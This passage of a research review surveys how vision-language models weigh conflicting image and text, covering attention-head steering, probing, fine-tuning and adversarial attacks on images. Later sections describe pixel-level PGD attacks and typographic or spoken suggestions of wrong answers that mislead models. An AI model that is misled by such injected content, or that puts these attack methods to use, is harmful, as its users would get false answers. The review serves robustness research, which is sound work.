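To steer a model, Pan and colleagues changed how much these 30 heads attend to each source. They added up to 30 to the raw attention scores of tokens from the source they wanted the model to trust, and subtracted the same amount for tokens from the other source, with larger changes for higher-ranked heads. A head exponentiates its scores to get attention weights, so adding a constant to a score multiplies the weight. For the top head, the changes multiply the trusted source's weight relative to the other's by about $e^{60}$, or $10^{26}$, which leaves almost no weight on the other source. The remaining heads can still use both sources.

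The table shows the percentage of MC² examples on which each model gave the image's or the text's answer. The last two columns show accuracy with a single source.

| Model | Image, no steering | Text, no steering | Image, steered to image | Text, steered to text | Image alone | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 | 42.2 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 | 55.3 | 59.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.3 |
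| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 | 56.8 | 51.7 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 85.8 |

When steered towards the text, all four models gave the text's answer nearly as often as they did with no image. Steering towards the image brought Qwen3-VL-8B within 6 points of its image-only accuracy but left the other three 25 to 31 points short. The passage states or strongly implies its answer, so a few unsteered heads may be enough to pass it on.

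The effect of steering depends on which heads are chosen. Steering 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B towards the image hardly changed its answers (47.5% followed the image). Steering 30 random heads from the same layers as the arbitration heads raised the figure only to 54.8%. Steering every head gave 77.1%, slightly less than steering the 30 arbitration heads.

Steering the same heads also worked on three other benchmarks without a new search. On MMCD, a set of simple colored shapes with false captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the image in 7% of examples before steering, in 100% when steered toward the image, and in 0% when steered toward the text. The effect was weaker on CorrelationQA, which pairs a written riddle with a misleading picture. There, steering Qwen3-VL-8B toward the image raised image-based answers from 20% to 47%.

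In all these tests, someone has to tell the system which source to trust. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that removing the other source may then work as well as steering. They also tried steering only when the image-only and text-only predictions differed enough to suggest a conflict. This check correctly identified 83% of conflicting inputs and 74% of agreeing ones, but it requires two extra runs of the model and doesn't identify which source is right.

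### Information that the model has but doesn't use

A model could give the text's answer because information about the image never reached its later layers. Hua and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from the model's internal vectors. On Pascal VOC, probes could recover both the object in the picture and the object in the caption with very high accuracy after the early layers. This was true whichever source the question asked about, and for all four models, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, which often gave the image's answer when asked about the caption.

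Another probe detected whether the picture and caption agreed, with accuracy near 100% in the final layers. These models therefore contained the information needed to detect the conflict. But as Hua and colleagues point out, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information.

To see which source influenced the internal vectors more, they then sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were classes and checked whether the clusters matched the image labels or the caption labels better. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vectors for Pascal VOC grouped by whichever source the question asked about. On CIFAR-100, where the model did badly on questions about images, they grouped by caption even when the question was about the image. Across models, datasets and tasks, the difference between how well the clusters matched the two sets of labels correlated with accuracy at 0.94. Some of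 this correlation is expected because the vectors come from the last layer, where the answer is almost settled.

Hua and colleagues also multiplied the output of single attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by factors between −10 and 10. Some heads, which they call promotion heads, push the model toward one source regardless of the question. Others, called router heads, push it toward the source named in the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the output of one head of each kind is multiplied by 10.

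| Head | Pascal VOC, asked about image | Pascal VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-10, asked about image | CIFAR-10, asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | +3.5 | +6.3 | +9.9 | −0.2 |
| Image promotion | +4.6 | −31.0 | +12.9 | −7.7 |
| Caption promotion | −18.3 | +10.3 | −9.7 | +1.0 |

The researchers found these heads using 100 image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC, so the CIFAR-10 results show that the heads' roles carry over to other images. The router head is the most interesting for practical use because it can improve answers about either source, but it is only a partial remedy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images rose only from 34.5% to 44.5%, and accuracy on questions about captions for bird photographs fell by 4.9 points.

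### Whether a blue banana looks blue to the model

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models take in the visual fact but fail to act on it. The study tested ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters on pictures such as a blue banana. The pictures came without a text passage, so they conflicted only with the models' stored knowledge.

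They compared the internal vectors for the blue banana with those for an ordinary yellow one. The two sets differed about as much when the model wrongly said "yellow" as when it answered correctly, with the average difference in correct cases between 0.81 and 1.20 times that in failures, depending on the model. If the models had failed to register the color, the vectors should have been more alike in the failures. Probes could also identify the color from early layers about equally well in both cases.

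Some cases were probably put in the wrong group. A case counted as a failure if the score for "yellow" was higher than the score for "blue" at the last layer. InternVL2-8B failed on 43% of the color examples by this measure, but in a later test on 293 of the same 493 examples, it answered 83.6% correctly before any intervention. Many of the cases counted as failures were probably correct answers, which would make the two groups look alike whatever the cause of the real errors. The mismatch is smaller for Qwen2-VL-7B and goes the other way for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it doesn't undermine the whole result.

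Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used activation patching, but on whole layers instead of single heads. While a model processed the blue banana, they replaced the model's vectors at one layer with those from the yellow banana. Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60 to 84% of answers from the picture's color to the usual one. Replacing only the vectors at image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at text tokens changed at most 2% of answers to the usual color.

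This shows that the answer still depends on the image tokens at that layer. It is weaker evidence about how the model resolves the conflict, because the replacement vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana. With those vectors in place, "yellow" is the correct answer, so a model with no conflict to resolve should also switch to it.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in which image information reached the answer largely through the question tokens. If that information had already moved into the question tokens by the patched layer, replacing the text tokens should have had a larger effect. The two studies used different questions and interventions, and LLaVA-1.5-13B behaved differently in each, so the route may depend on the task.

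Replacing only the vector at the last position switched just 0 to 1% of answers from the picture's color to the usual one. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' result. They found their attention heads by patching at the last position, but they looked for small changes in the margin, and they steered the heads at every position.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues themselves had modest success correcting the errors. Pushing the vectors in early layers towards the pattern for recolored objects improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. One might have hoped for a larger gain if the model already encodes the visual fact and only needs to act on it.

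*When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, another study of conflicts between images and stored knowledge, gives some evidence that the same attention heads matter across datasets. Of the 20 heads that most favored the image, 13 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3 were also among the top 20 on a second set of images.

### Adding a direction to the vectors

Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who built MC², steer a model without looking for particular heads. They give it each question twice, once with an instruction to use the image and once with an instruction to use the text. They then subtract one internal vector from the other at a chosen layer and average over $N$ questions:

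$$u = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(x_i^{T} - x_i^{V}\right)$$

Here $x_i^T$ is the last token's vector when the instruction favors the text, and $x_i^V$ is the corresponding vector when the instruction favors the image. The average $u$ points from image-following towards text-following. The researchers scale $u$ to about the length of an ordinary internal vector, then add it at every position to steer the model towards the text or subtract it to steer the model towards the image.

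This raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of image-based answers on MC² from 15.3% to 48.1%, while an instruction alone raised it to 32.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's text-based answers rose from 35.4% to 63.6%, but showing the model four worked examples in the prompt raised them almost as much, to 61.1%.

At twice the normal strength, the method left LLaVA-OneVision-7B unable to produce sensible language, and the model gave the desired answer only 3.9% of the time, down from 57.1%. The method also fails on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which follows the two instructions too poorly for their difference to give a useful direction. That model has one of the strongest text preferences on MC², so it is one of the models where a correction towards the image would be most useful.

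### An imbalance in the training data

These experiments change a preference but don't show where it came from. Deng and colleagues suggest it comes from training on far more text-only examples than examples with images, and offer a theorem in support.

Suppose the training data contain $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with both images and text. The theorem assumes that each kind comes from its own fixed distribution, with examples drawn independently, and that training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $N + M$ examples. Loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The theorem also limits the size of the model's weights and of the loss, and requires that small changes in the inputs to the loss and activation functions can't cause sudden jumps. Then, with high probability and leaving out constant factors, the expected losses on new examples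 satisfy

$$L_{\text{text}} \lesssim A_{\text{text}} + \frac{M}{N+M} D + G$$

$$L_{\text{multi}} \lesssim A_{\text{multi}} + \frac{N}{N+M} D + G$$

- $A_{\text{text}}$ and $A_{\text{multi}}$ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of data if it had to handle only that kind.
- $D$ is the largest difference between the losses on the two kinds of data, over all permitted parameter settings.
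- $G$ is the error from having a limited number of examples, and it shrinks as $N + M$ grows.

If there are nine text-only examples for every one with an image, the limit on the text-only loss includes 10% of $D$, while the limit on the loss for examples with images includes 90%. Deng and colleagues conclude that this imbalance may leave models worse at handling images and text together, and so inclined to trust the text.

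The last step doesn't follow from the theorem. The two expressions are upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't mean a higher actual loss. Even if the loss were higher, the theorem doesn't cover inputs that contradict each other. A model that is bad at combining images and text might ignore the text as easily as the image. The theorem also assumes a single training run on all the data, whereas developers usually train the language model first and add images later. The imbalance is a plausible cause of text preference, but the theorem adds little support for it.

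Retraining experiments give better evidence that training affects which source a model trusts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained three models on examples that rewarded the opposite of their original preference. The preference moved further when more of the examples contained conflicting sources, and it moved further in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in the 3-billion-parameter version. But these examples taught the new preference directly, so they don't show that the imbalance in training data caused the original one. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with different proportions of text-only data.

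### What a thousand training examples change

Deng and colleagues also tried to correct the preference by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further. They used 1,000 examples, split equally among text-only questions, ordinary questions about images, and questions about images with a true, false or irrelevant description. The table shows percentage accuracy on photographs.

| Model | Version | No description | True description | False description |
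|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Original | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Told to focus on the image | 79.5 | 92.3 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Fine-tuned | 77.5 | 87.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Told to focus on the image | 85.5 | 92.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuned | 84.2 | 87.0 | 82.7 |

Such a small amount of training could hardly have improved LLaVA-NeXT-7B's vision much, and the model's accuracy without a description fell slightly. The training must have mainly changed how the model uses the description.

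Training a model to resist false text can also make true text less useful to it. Before fine-tuning, a true description raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 7 points, but afterward the gain was only 3. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the gain fell from 13 points to 10. This matters for adversarial images because true text might protect a model when somebody has altered the image.

Text-only examples were useful in the mixture because, without them, the fine-tuned model tended to reject both true and false descriptions. A developer who took the imbalance theory as a reason to use less text could make this problem worse.

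The benefits carried over unevenly to other tasks. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy over true, false and irrelevant text rose from 46% to 72% on recognizing brands in web pages, but only from 51% to 56% on documents and from 41.0% to 41.6% on mathematics.

### Less text preference, or less dependence on order

Lee and colleagues had a harder goal, which was to make a model treat text and pictures of text evenly, whichever came first. After an instruction to consider both sources failed to do this reliably, they tried three other methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the image-over-text gap on ConflictQA before and after each method, where zero means no preference.

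| Method | Image first, before | Image first, after | Text first, before | Text first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on conflicts | −69 | −67 | +74 | +52 |
| Preference training | −69 | −88 | +68 | +66 |
| Steering towards text | −39 | −87 | +78 | +60 |

Preference training, here direct preference optimization, trains the model to favor the better answer in each pair it is shown. The steering follows Zhang, Ma and colleagues, and the figures are for the greatest steering strength that Lee and colleagues report. Both steering and preference training reduced the preference for images when the text came first, but made the preference for text much stronger when the image came first, so they moved the model towards text in general without making it more even-handed.

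Fine-tuning was the only one of the three that moved both gaps towards zero, but it barely changed the gap with the image first. The two orders still differed by 119 points, down from 143. This may be partly because many of the training examples taught the model to answer correctly despite a false passage in an image, but none taught it to do so despite false text.

Deng and colleagues' much larger improvement is consistent with this, because they tested mainly on the kind of question and description they had trained on, and one source was always right. Lee and colleagues trained on other datasets and then tested on pairs of passages that were both false. Fine-tuning can teach a model to reject a familiar kind of false description while the order of two sources still affects which one it chooses.

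### Whether the same heads matter for adversarial images

The steering results show that a model's preference depends on internal computations that researchers can change without altering the image, the passage or the question. Pan and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have the same effect. However, they identified the attention heads using conflicts with ordinary photographs, and the closest they came to testing an attack was blurring the image. Steering towards the text worked at every level of blur, while steering towards the image became less effective.

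An adversarial image of the sky could make the same heads pass on "green" instead of "blue". Steering those heads towards a true passage should then help. But the altered pixels might also affect the answer through heads that were not among the top 30 because they had little influence in ordinary conflicts. We can't tell from the results for ordinary photographs which of these happens.

Activation patching could test whether the attack depends on the same heads as ordinary conflicts between image and text. A researcher could record the heads' outputs while the model processes the original photograph with a true passage, then insert them while it processes the adversarial version with the same passage. If restoring the outputs of the 30 arbitration heads brought back the right answer, and restoring those of 30 other heads from the same layers did not, the attack would depend on the arbitration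 heads too. Pan and colleagues did not run this test.

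## Attacks on the image while the text stays true

Since at least 2017, researchers have attacked models that answer questions about pictures, usually by changing only the picture. But in most of these tests, the only text was the question, which indicates what to look for but doesn't describe the picture.

### Wrong answers that fit the question

*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes targeted attacks on MCB and N2NMN, two models much older than today's VLMs. MCB, which won a visual question answering competition in 2016, uses the same network for every question, while N2NMN assembles a different one for each.

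The researchers hand-picked 100 combinations of a picture, a question and a wrong target answer. Both models had answered the question correctly from the original picture, and the target was a plausible answer to the question. All 100 attacks succeeded on both models. In a larger test, with 6,000 question-answer pairs and five pictures, 94% to 96% of attacks succeeded. The larger test paired questions and pictures at random, so there was often no correct answer to overturn. The hand-picked cases are therefore better evidence that an attack can overturn a correct answer.

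When the target was the wrong kind of answer, such as a number for a question about color, the attacks succeeded only 7.8% of the time against MCB and 4.6% against N2NMN. But a low success rate for targeted attacks doesn't mean that the model's answers were right. In one case, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target was "partly". MCB never gave that answer, but its top choice was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%, which doesn't answer the question either.

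The choice of picture hardly mattered. In a test with ten question-answer pairs and 5,000 pictures, the attack succeeded on every picture for nine of the pairs and on none for the tenth. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a language prior, meaning the models had learned which answers usually go with which questions. In Barua and colleagues' proposed rule for adding evidence, this would be part of the prior $\pi_0$. An answer like "partly" has such a low prior probability that the altered picture can't supply enough evidence for it.

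N2NMN depended more on such habits than MCB did. It gave fewer distinct answers, often regardless of the picture, and was somewhat harder to fool. This seems to be weak early support for the idea that relying on language protects a model. In the larger test, attacks succeeded about equally often on both models, though N2NMN was less confident in the wrong answers. The two models also differed in design and training data. Finally, knowing which answers suit a question is different from trusting a passage that describes the picture.

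### Ruined captions and nearly intact science scores

In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tested the early VLMs LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP. They made untargeted attacks on the image encoder alone, without using the question.

One test was caption retrieval. The model described a photograph in a short sentence, and the researchers searched a large set of human captions for the one closest to that sentence. The model scored a point if the closest caption belonged to the right photograph. Other tests used question sets, including VQAv2 and ScienceQA. ScienceQA contains multiple-choice science questions that often come with background text.

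The table gives percentage scores under PGD, a standard attack method. The small change moves each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range (about 3%) and is almost invisible. The large change moves it by up to 20% and is obvious to a person.

| Test | Model | Original image | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval | LLaVA | 36.6 | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Caption retrieval | BLIP2 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
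| Caption retrieval | InstructBLIP | 37.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| VQAv2 | LLaVA | 78.4 | 64.4 | 51.2 |
| VQAv2 | BLIP2 | 66.9 | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| VQAv2 | InstructBLIP | 76.1 | 56.3 | 42.8 |
| ScienceQA | LLaVA | 71.6 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| ScienceQA | BLIP2 | 74.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| ScienceQA | InstructBLIP | 45.1 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

The attack removed almost all of BLIP2's ability to describe photographs, but the model's ScienceQA score fell by only 5 points. Cui and colleagues suggest that the attack targets whatever a general description of the picture would mention, so it may not affect questions about something else. They add that the text that comes with a question may help the model.

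Some of their examples support the first reason. After an attack on a photograph of a white cockatoo, LLaVA described it as a painting of a forest with strange creatures. When asked what animal the image showed, the model answered "human". But it still gave the animal's color as white and named palm trees as the sign of a tropical location.

LLaVA lost the most accuracy on questions beginning with "what" and the least on those beginning with words like "is", "has" or "can". Cui and colleagues take this to mean that the attack affects only what it targets. But "is", "has" and "can" questions usually have a yes/no answer, so a model could guess about half of them correctly without the image. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the attack had damaged everything in the picture equally.

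Later work suggests that one altered picture can affect a model's answers to some questions but not others. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) alter images to protect privacy, so that a VLM should refuse harmful questions about a picture but still answer legitimate ones.

### Questions that don't need the image

Cui and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the ScienceQA scores. If a model can answer a question without the picture, ruining the picture won't change the answer.

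This applies to a large part of ScienceQA. *MMICL* (2023) divides the 2,017 test questions that have pictures into 1,012 that require the picture and 1,005 that don't. One question that doesn't require it is which animal is camouflaged among dead leaves, the strawberry poison frog or the Surinam horned frog. Someone who knows the animals can answer from their names. A question about which property "these three objects" share can't be answered without seeing the picture.

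Tests with the pictures removed support the same conclusion. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes text-only tests of 22 language models and 16 VLMs. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) cites that work as showing that a language model can solve more than half of the ScienceQA questions from the text alone.

*MM-BigBench* (2023) has the most useful comparison because it includes Flan-T5-XXL, the language model inside Cui and colleagues' version of BLIP2. Flan-T5-XXL scored 67.4% on ScienceQA without pictures. BLIP2 scored 74.2% with them, so the pictures added only about 7 points.

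An attack can take away only what the picture contributes, unless it makes the picture actively misleading. It makes sense, then, to compare the loss with that contribution:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{no image}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy with the original picture, the attacked picture or no picture. Cui and colleagues' figures for BLIP2 under the small PGD change give a share of (74.7 − 69.7) / (74.7 − 67.4), or about 0.7. The model's accuracy fell by only 7% in relative terms, but it may have lost more than two thirds of the accuracy that the picture added. The large change lowered accuracy to 63.1%, below the 67.4% that the language model reached with no picture.

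These figures are rough, since the two studies used different prompts and *MM-BigBench* reports each model's best result from ten prompts. Taking the best result probably didn't raise the text-only score much, because Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy on ScienceQA hardly varied between prompts. The attack method matters more. With APGD, a variant of PGD, the small change lowered BLIP2's ScienceQA score by only about 1 point, or roughly 15% of the picture's contribution, although it also ruined the model's captions.

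Questions that can be answered without the picture can't fully explain why LLaVA lost less here than in caption retrieval. If its 2.8-point loss under the small PGD change came entirely from the half of the questions that require a picture, it would have lost about 5.6 points on those, still far less than in caption retrieval. The remaining difference may be because the attacks weren't tailored to the question, or because the multiple-choice options are easy to guess.

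When a question can be answered without the picture, a model's correct answer under an image attack may come from its training rather than from the text in the prompt. *MMEvalPro* (2024) distinguishes questions that the text answers from those that a model can guess from its training. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the example of a question about the color of a sidewalk, which a model can answer with "gray" from stored knowledge alone, even if the picture has been attacked.

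Models can also answer many questions in other widely used benchmarks without the image. In *MMGist* (2026), models that received only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set about diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Researchers also still use ScienceQA to measure robustness, as in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), which notes that models can answer many of its questions from language alone. Robustness studies that use these benchmarks should report accuracy without the image alongside accuracy with the attacked image.

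### A true description of the object

Cui and colleagues also tested directly whether true text helps. They asked the three VLMs to name the main object in a photograph, then repeated the question with one extra sentence in the prompt, a general description of that kind of object generated by LLaVA. For a photograph of a sheep, for example, the sentence would describe sheep in general. They used the same attacks with and without the sentence.

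The table shows the percentage of objects that each model named correctly.

| Model | Description in prompt | Original image | PGD, small change | PGD, large change | APGD, large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 87.5 | 48.3 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA | True | 93.7 | 73.6 | 57.1 | 37.7 |
| BLIP2 | None | 86.5 | 28.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| BLIP2 | True | 97.7 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 89.9 | 21.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
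| InstructBLIP | True | 88.9 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 89.2 |

The description helped every model under every attack in the table. Without it, the same attacks cut BLIP2's and InstructBLIP's scores to almost zero, so these results, unlike the ScienceQA scores, can't be explained by the models not needing the pictures.

When also given the description, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP did better when the picture was more damaged. BLIP2 named slightly more objects correctly from the most damaged photographs than from the originals. Cui and colleagues suspect that the two models ignored the ruined picture and took their answer from the description. This would make sense if a small change makes the encoder represent a different object, which is evidence for a wrong answer, while a large change leaves nothing recognizable and so little evidence for any answer.

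Unlike BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, LLaVA got worse as the change grew, even when it had the description. Cui and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the models connect pictures and text, but they did not test this explanation. LLaVA passes its visual tokens to the language model separately from the text, whereas BLIP2 and InstructBLIP first process the picture with an extra network called a Q-Former.

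The prompt contained only one description, and it always matched the correct object. A model could therefore score well by naming whatever object it described. Testing whether the models did this would have required descriptions of wrong objects as well.

Their final experiment comes closer to such a test. For each photograph, they chose 20 kinds of object, including the right one, and asked LLaVA about each kind separately, along with a description of that kind. They counted the kind LLaVA was most confident about as its answer. Copying no longer helps, because 19 of the 20 descriptions describe the wrong object. LLaVA's accuracy was 65.3% with the small PGD change and 35.9% with the large one, lower than when it saw only the right description (73.6% and 57.1%), so copying may explain some of the earlier benefit.

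Both figures are still higher than LLaVA's accuracy without any description, but choosing among 20 candidates is an easier task. On ImageNet, the new procedure raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 28.1% to 90.6%. That improvement can't be protection against attacks, so some of the improvement on attacked photographs probably isn't either.

### One corrupted source against two intact ones

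If only one of several sources has been altered and the rest agree, a model might be expected to follow the majority. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on specialized networks with three inputs, which are not VLMs but also have to combine sources.

One network used the words, sound and video of movie review clips to judge whether the reviews were positive or negative. Its accuracy was 79.8% on unaltered clips. An attack on the video alone cut this to 51.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A network trained without video scored 73.4%, so most of the drop came from the attacked video misleading the model rather than from the loss of useful video.

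Other tasks gave more extreme results. When Yang and colleagues attacked the video frames, the score of a network that identified kitchen actions from frames, motion and sound fell from 30.2% to 0%. Without frames it would have scored 21.9%. In a driving task, a network detected cars from a camera image and two depth maps. Attacking the camera image cut its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 93.5 to 14.3. A network that never used the camera scored 90.4.

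Averaging the outputs of three separate networks didn't prevent this. In an average of scores, one network can give a wrong answer a score high enough to outweigh the other two, unlike in a vote, where each network counts once.

Yang and colleagues then added a component that compares the three sources and reduces the influence of whichever doesn't match the others. They trained this component on attacked inputs, leaving the parts that process each source unchanged. Accuracy on movie reviews with attacked video rose from 51.2% to 69.9%, and precision for cars with an attacked camera image rose from 14.3 to 85.1. The attacker had full knowledge of the defense. True information from other sources was much more useful once the model was trained to compare them.

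This method is harder to apply to one picture and one passage. When two of three sources agree, they can reveal that the third is wrong, but a disagreement between only two sources doesn't show which one to distrust. To decide, a VLM would have to notice something odd about the picture itself or rely on other knowledge.

### A sturdier image encoder

More recent work has focused on the image encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different image encoders. The standard version uses CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The others use encoders whose training included adversarial images.

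The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 and combined several attempts on each picture.

| Image encoder | Original images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the rest of the model also trained on attacks | 49.4% | 30.2% |

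FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP trained further on adversarial images while staying close to CLIP's original outputs. AdvXLCLIP-L was instead trained from the start on adversarial images paired with text, at a very large scale. With this encoder, the model kept half of its accuracy under the strongest attack and lost less than 3 points on ordinary pictures.

The last row shows that the rest of the model matters too. Malik and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the connecting network and language model on attacked pictures, which added about 4 points. With standard CLIP as the encoder, the same training lowered accuracy on original pictures to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero. The language model can apparently learn to handle attacked pictures only if the encoder still gives it some reliable information.

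A more robust encoder also protected against targeted attacks. Malik and colleagues tried to make the model produce a chosen caption and succeeded nearly every time with standard CLIP, but rarely with AdvXLCLIP-L. They tested only 25 images, with three target captions for each.

These results also suggest that LLaVA is less resilient than it appeared in Cui and colleagues' tests. On VQAv2, their small PGD change left LLaVA with 64% accuracy. Malik and colleagues allowed changes of the same size but used the question and the correct answer to compute them. Accuracy was then 26% under a single attack and 0% under the strongest one. The models differed in size (13 and 7 billion parameters), but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The questions in the earlier study probably appeared to protect the model partly because the attack ignored them.

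Malik and colleagues tried adding text to the prompt, either random text or a warning that the picture might be, or definitely was, adversarial. Under the strongest attack, these additions helped only marginally with standard CLIP and somewhat more with the sturdier encoder. Even a correct warning contains no information about what the original picture showed. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) rephrases the question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers. This improves accuracy under attack but also adds no information about the picture.

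Random noise worked better than extra text as a defense. When Malik and colleagues added noise to an attacked picture before the model saw it, the encoder's output moved closer to its output for the original, and accuracy rose from near zero to about the level of the more robust models. The optimized change thus depends on fine details that noise can disrupt. However, the defense fails against an attacker who knows everything about it.

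Other recent models also resist some attacks better than others. In tests by Zini and colleagues, letting attackers make larger changes to the image raised the success rate of targeted attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 9% to 25%, while the rate for Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2%. Untargeted attacks with the same larger changes succeeded at least 95% of the time on both models.

### The missing test with a true passage

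No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a VLM an adversarial image together with a true passage stating the answer. Cui and colleagues' experiment with object descriptions is still the closest, but their models date from 2023 and the descriptions were not about the particular photograph. Their attacks also did not account for the added sentence, so a harder test would use image changes designed to overcome it.

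In a direct test, researchers would give a model the altered photograph of the sky with a passage saying that the sky is blue, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy from the photograph alone and from the passage alone. Accuracy from the passage alone is the important baseline, as the network without video was for Yang and colleagues. Suppose a model answers 90% of such questions correctly from the passage alone, 5% from the altered photographs alone, and 60% from both. Adding the passage would have raised its accuracy by 55 points, but adding the photographs would still have lowered it by 30.

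## Image and text disturbances compared in the same model

If a model follows the image in most conflicts, the image might also be the easiest way to mislead it. Testing this requires attacking each source in the same model, but most attack research is on images. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compare in detail, 58 involve images or video. Three papers from 2026 disturb more than one source in the same models.

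### One false answer through three channels

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, gave models videos with sound and suggested a wrong answer. For a video of a cat, it might be "horse". They put the wrong answer in the text prompt, had a synthetic voice speak it over the soundtrack, or laid it over the picture as words. They used the same wrong answer for a given question in all three channels. Anyone watching can see the overlaid words, unlike the pixel changes in most adversarial images. The attacker also needs no access to the model's inner workings.

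The table shows how often, in per cent, a model gave the suggested wrong answer on two benchmarks. MMA-Bench asks some questions about what a clip shows and others about what it sounds like, with 49 possible labels. WorldSense asks multiple-choice questions about sound and picture together.

| Model | Question set | Prompt | Speech | Visible words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMA-Bench, visual | 58.7 | 24.3 | 50.3 |
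| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMA-Bench, sound | 72.3 | 34.9 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | WorldSense | 76.9 | 60.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | MMA-Bench, visual | 1.9 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | WorldSense | 36.6 | 48.3 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | MMA-Bench, visual | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | WorldSense | 53.8 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MMA-Bench, visual | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
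| Gemini 3.1 Pro | WorldSense | 46.6 | 32.2 | 41.0 |

The prompt was the most effective way to mislead Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on every question set. Visible words were most effective on the two Gemini Flash models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, visible words were most effective on MMA-Bench and the prompt was most effective on WorldSense. The WorldSense figures overstate the effect of the suggestions, because the models chose the suggested answer on 10 to 18% of questions even without a suggestion.

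For the Gemini models, the question set mattered more than the channel. The prompt misled Gemini 3.1 Pro on under 1% of visual questions in MMA-Bench and 47% of questions in WorldSense. Without an attack, its accuracy was 97% on MMA-Bench and 67% on WorldSense, so its own evidence was probably much weaker on WorldSense. The wording also differed between the benchmarks. For example, the spoken suggestion named an object in MMA-Bench but used the phrase "The answer is" in WorldSense.

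Messages in the three channels can differ in persuasiveness even when they all push the same wrong answer. In a separate test on WorldSense, Chen and Ghadiyaram had GPT-4o-mini write a more persuasive spoken sentence for each question. This raised the success rate of speech against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 64% to 82%, above the rate for the plain prompt. A better prompt might have exceeded 82%. The ranking therefore holds for these particular messages and may not hold for the channels in general.

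Speech and visible words together were far more effective at misleading Qwen2.5-Omni-7B when they suggested the same answer. On visual questions, they misled it 83% of the time, more than the sum of their separate rates. This would make sense if the model adds up evidence from both, since two suggestions that are each too weak to change an answer may be strong enough together.

### Damaged pictures and garbled instructions

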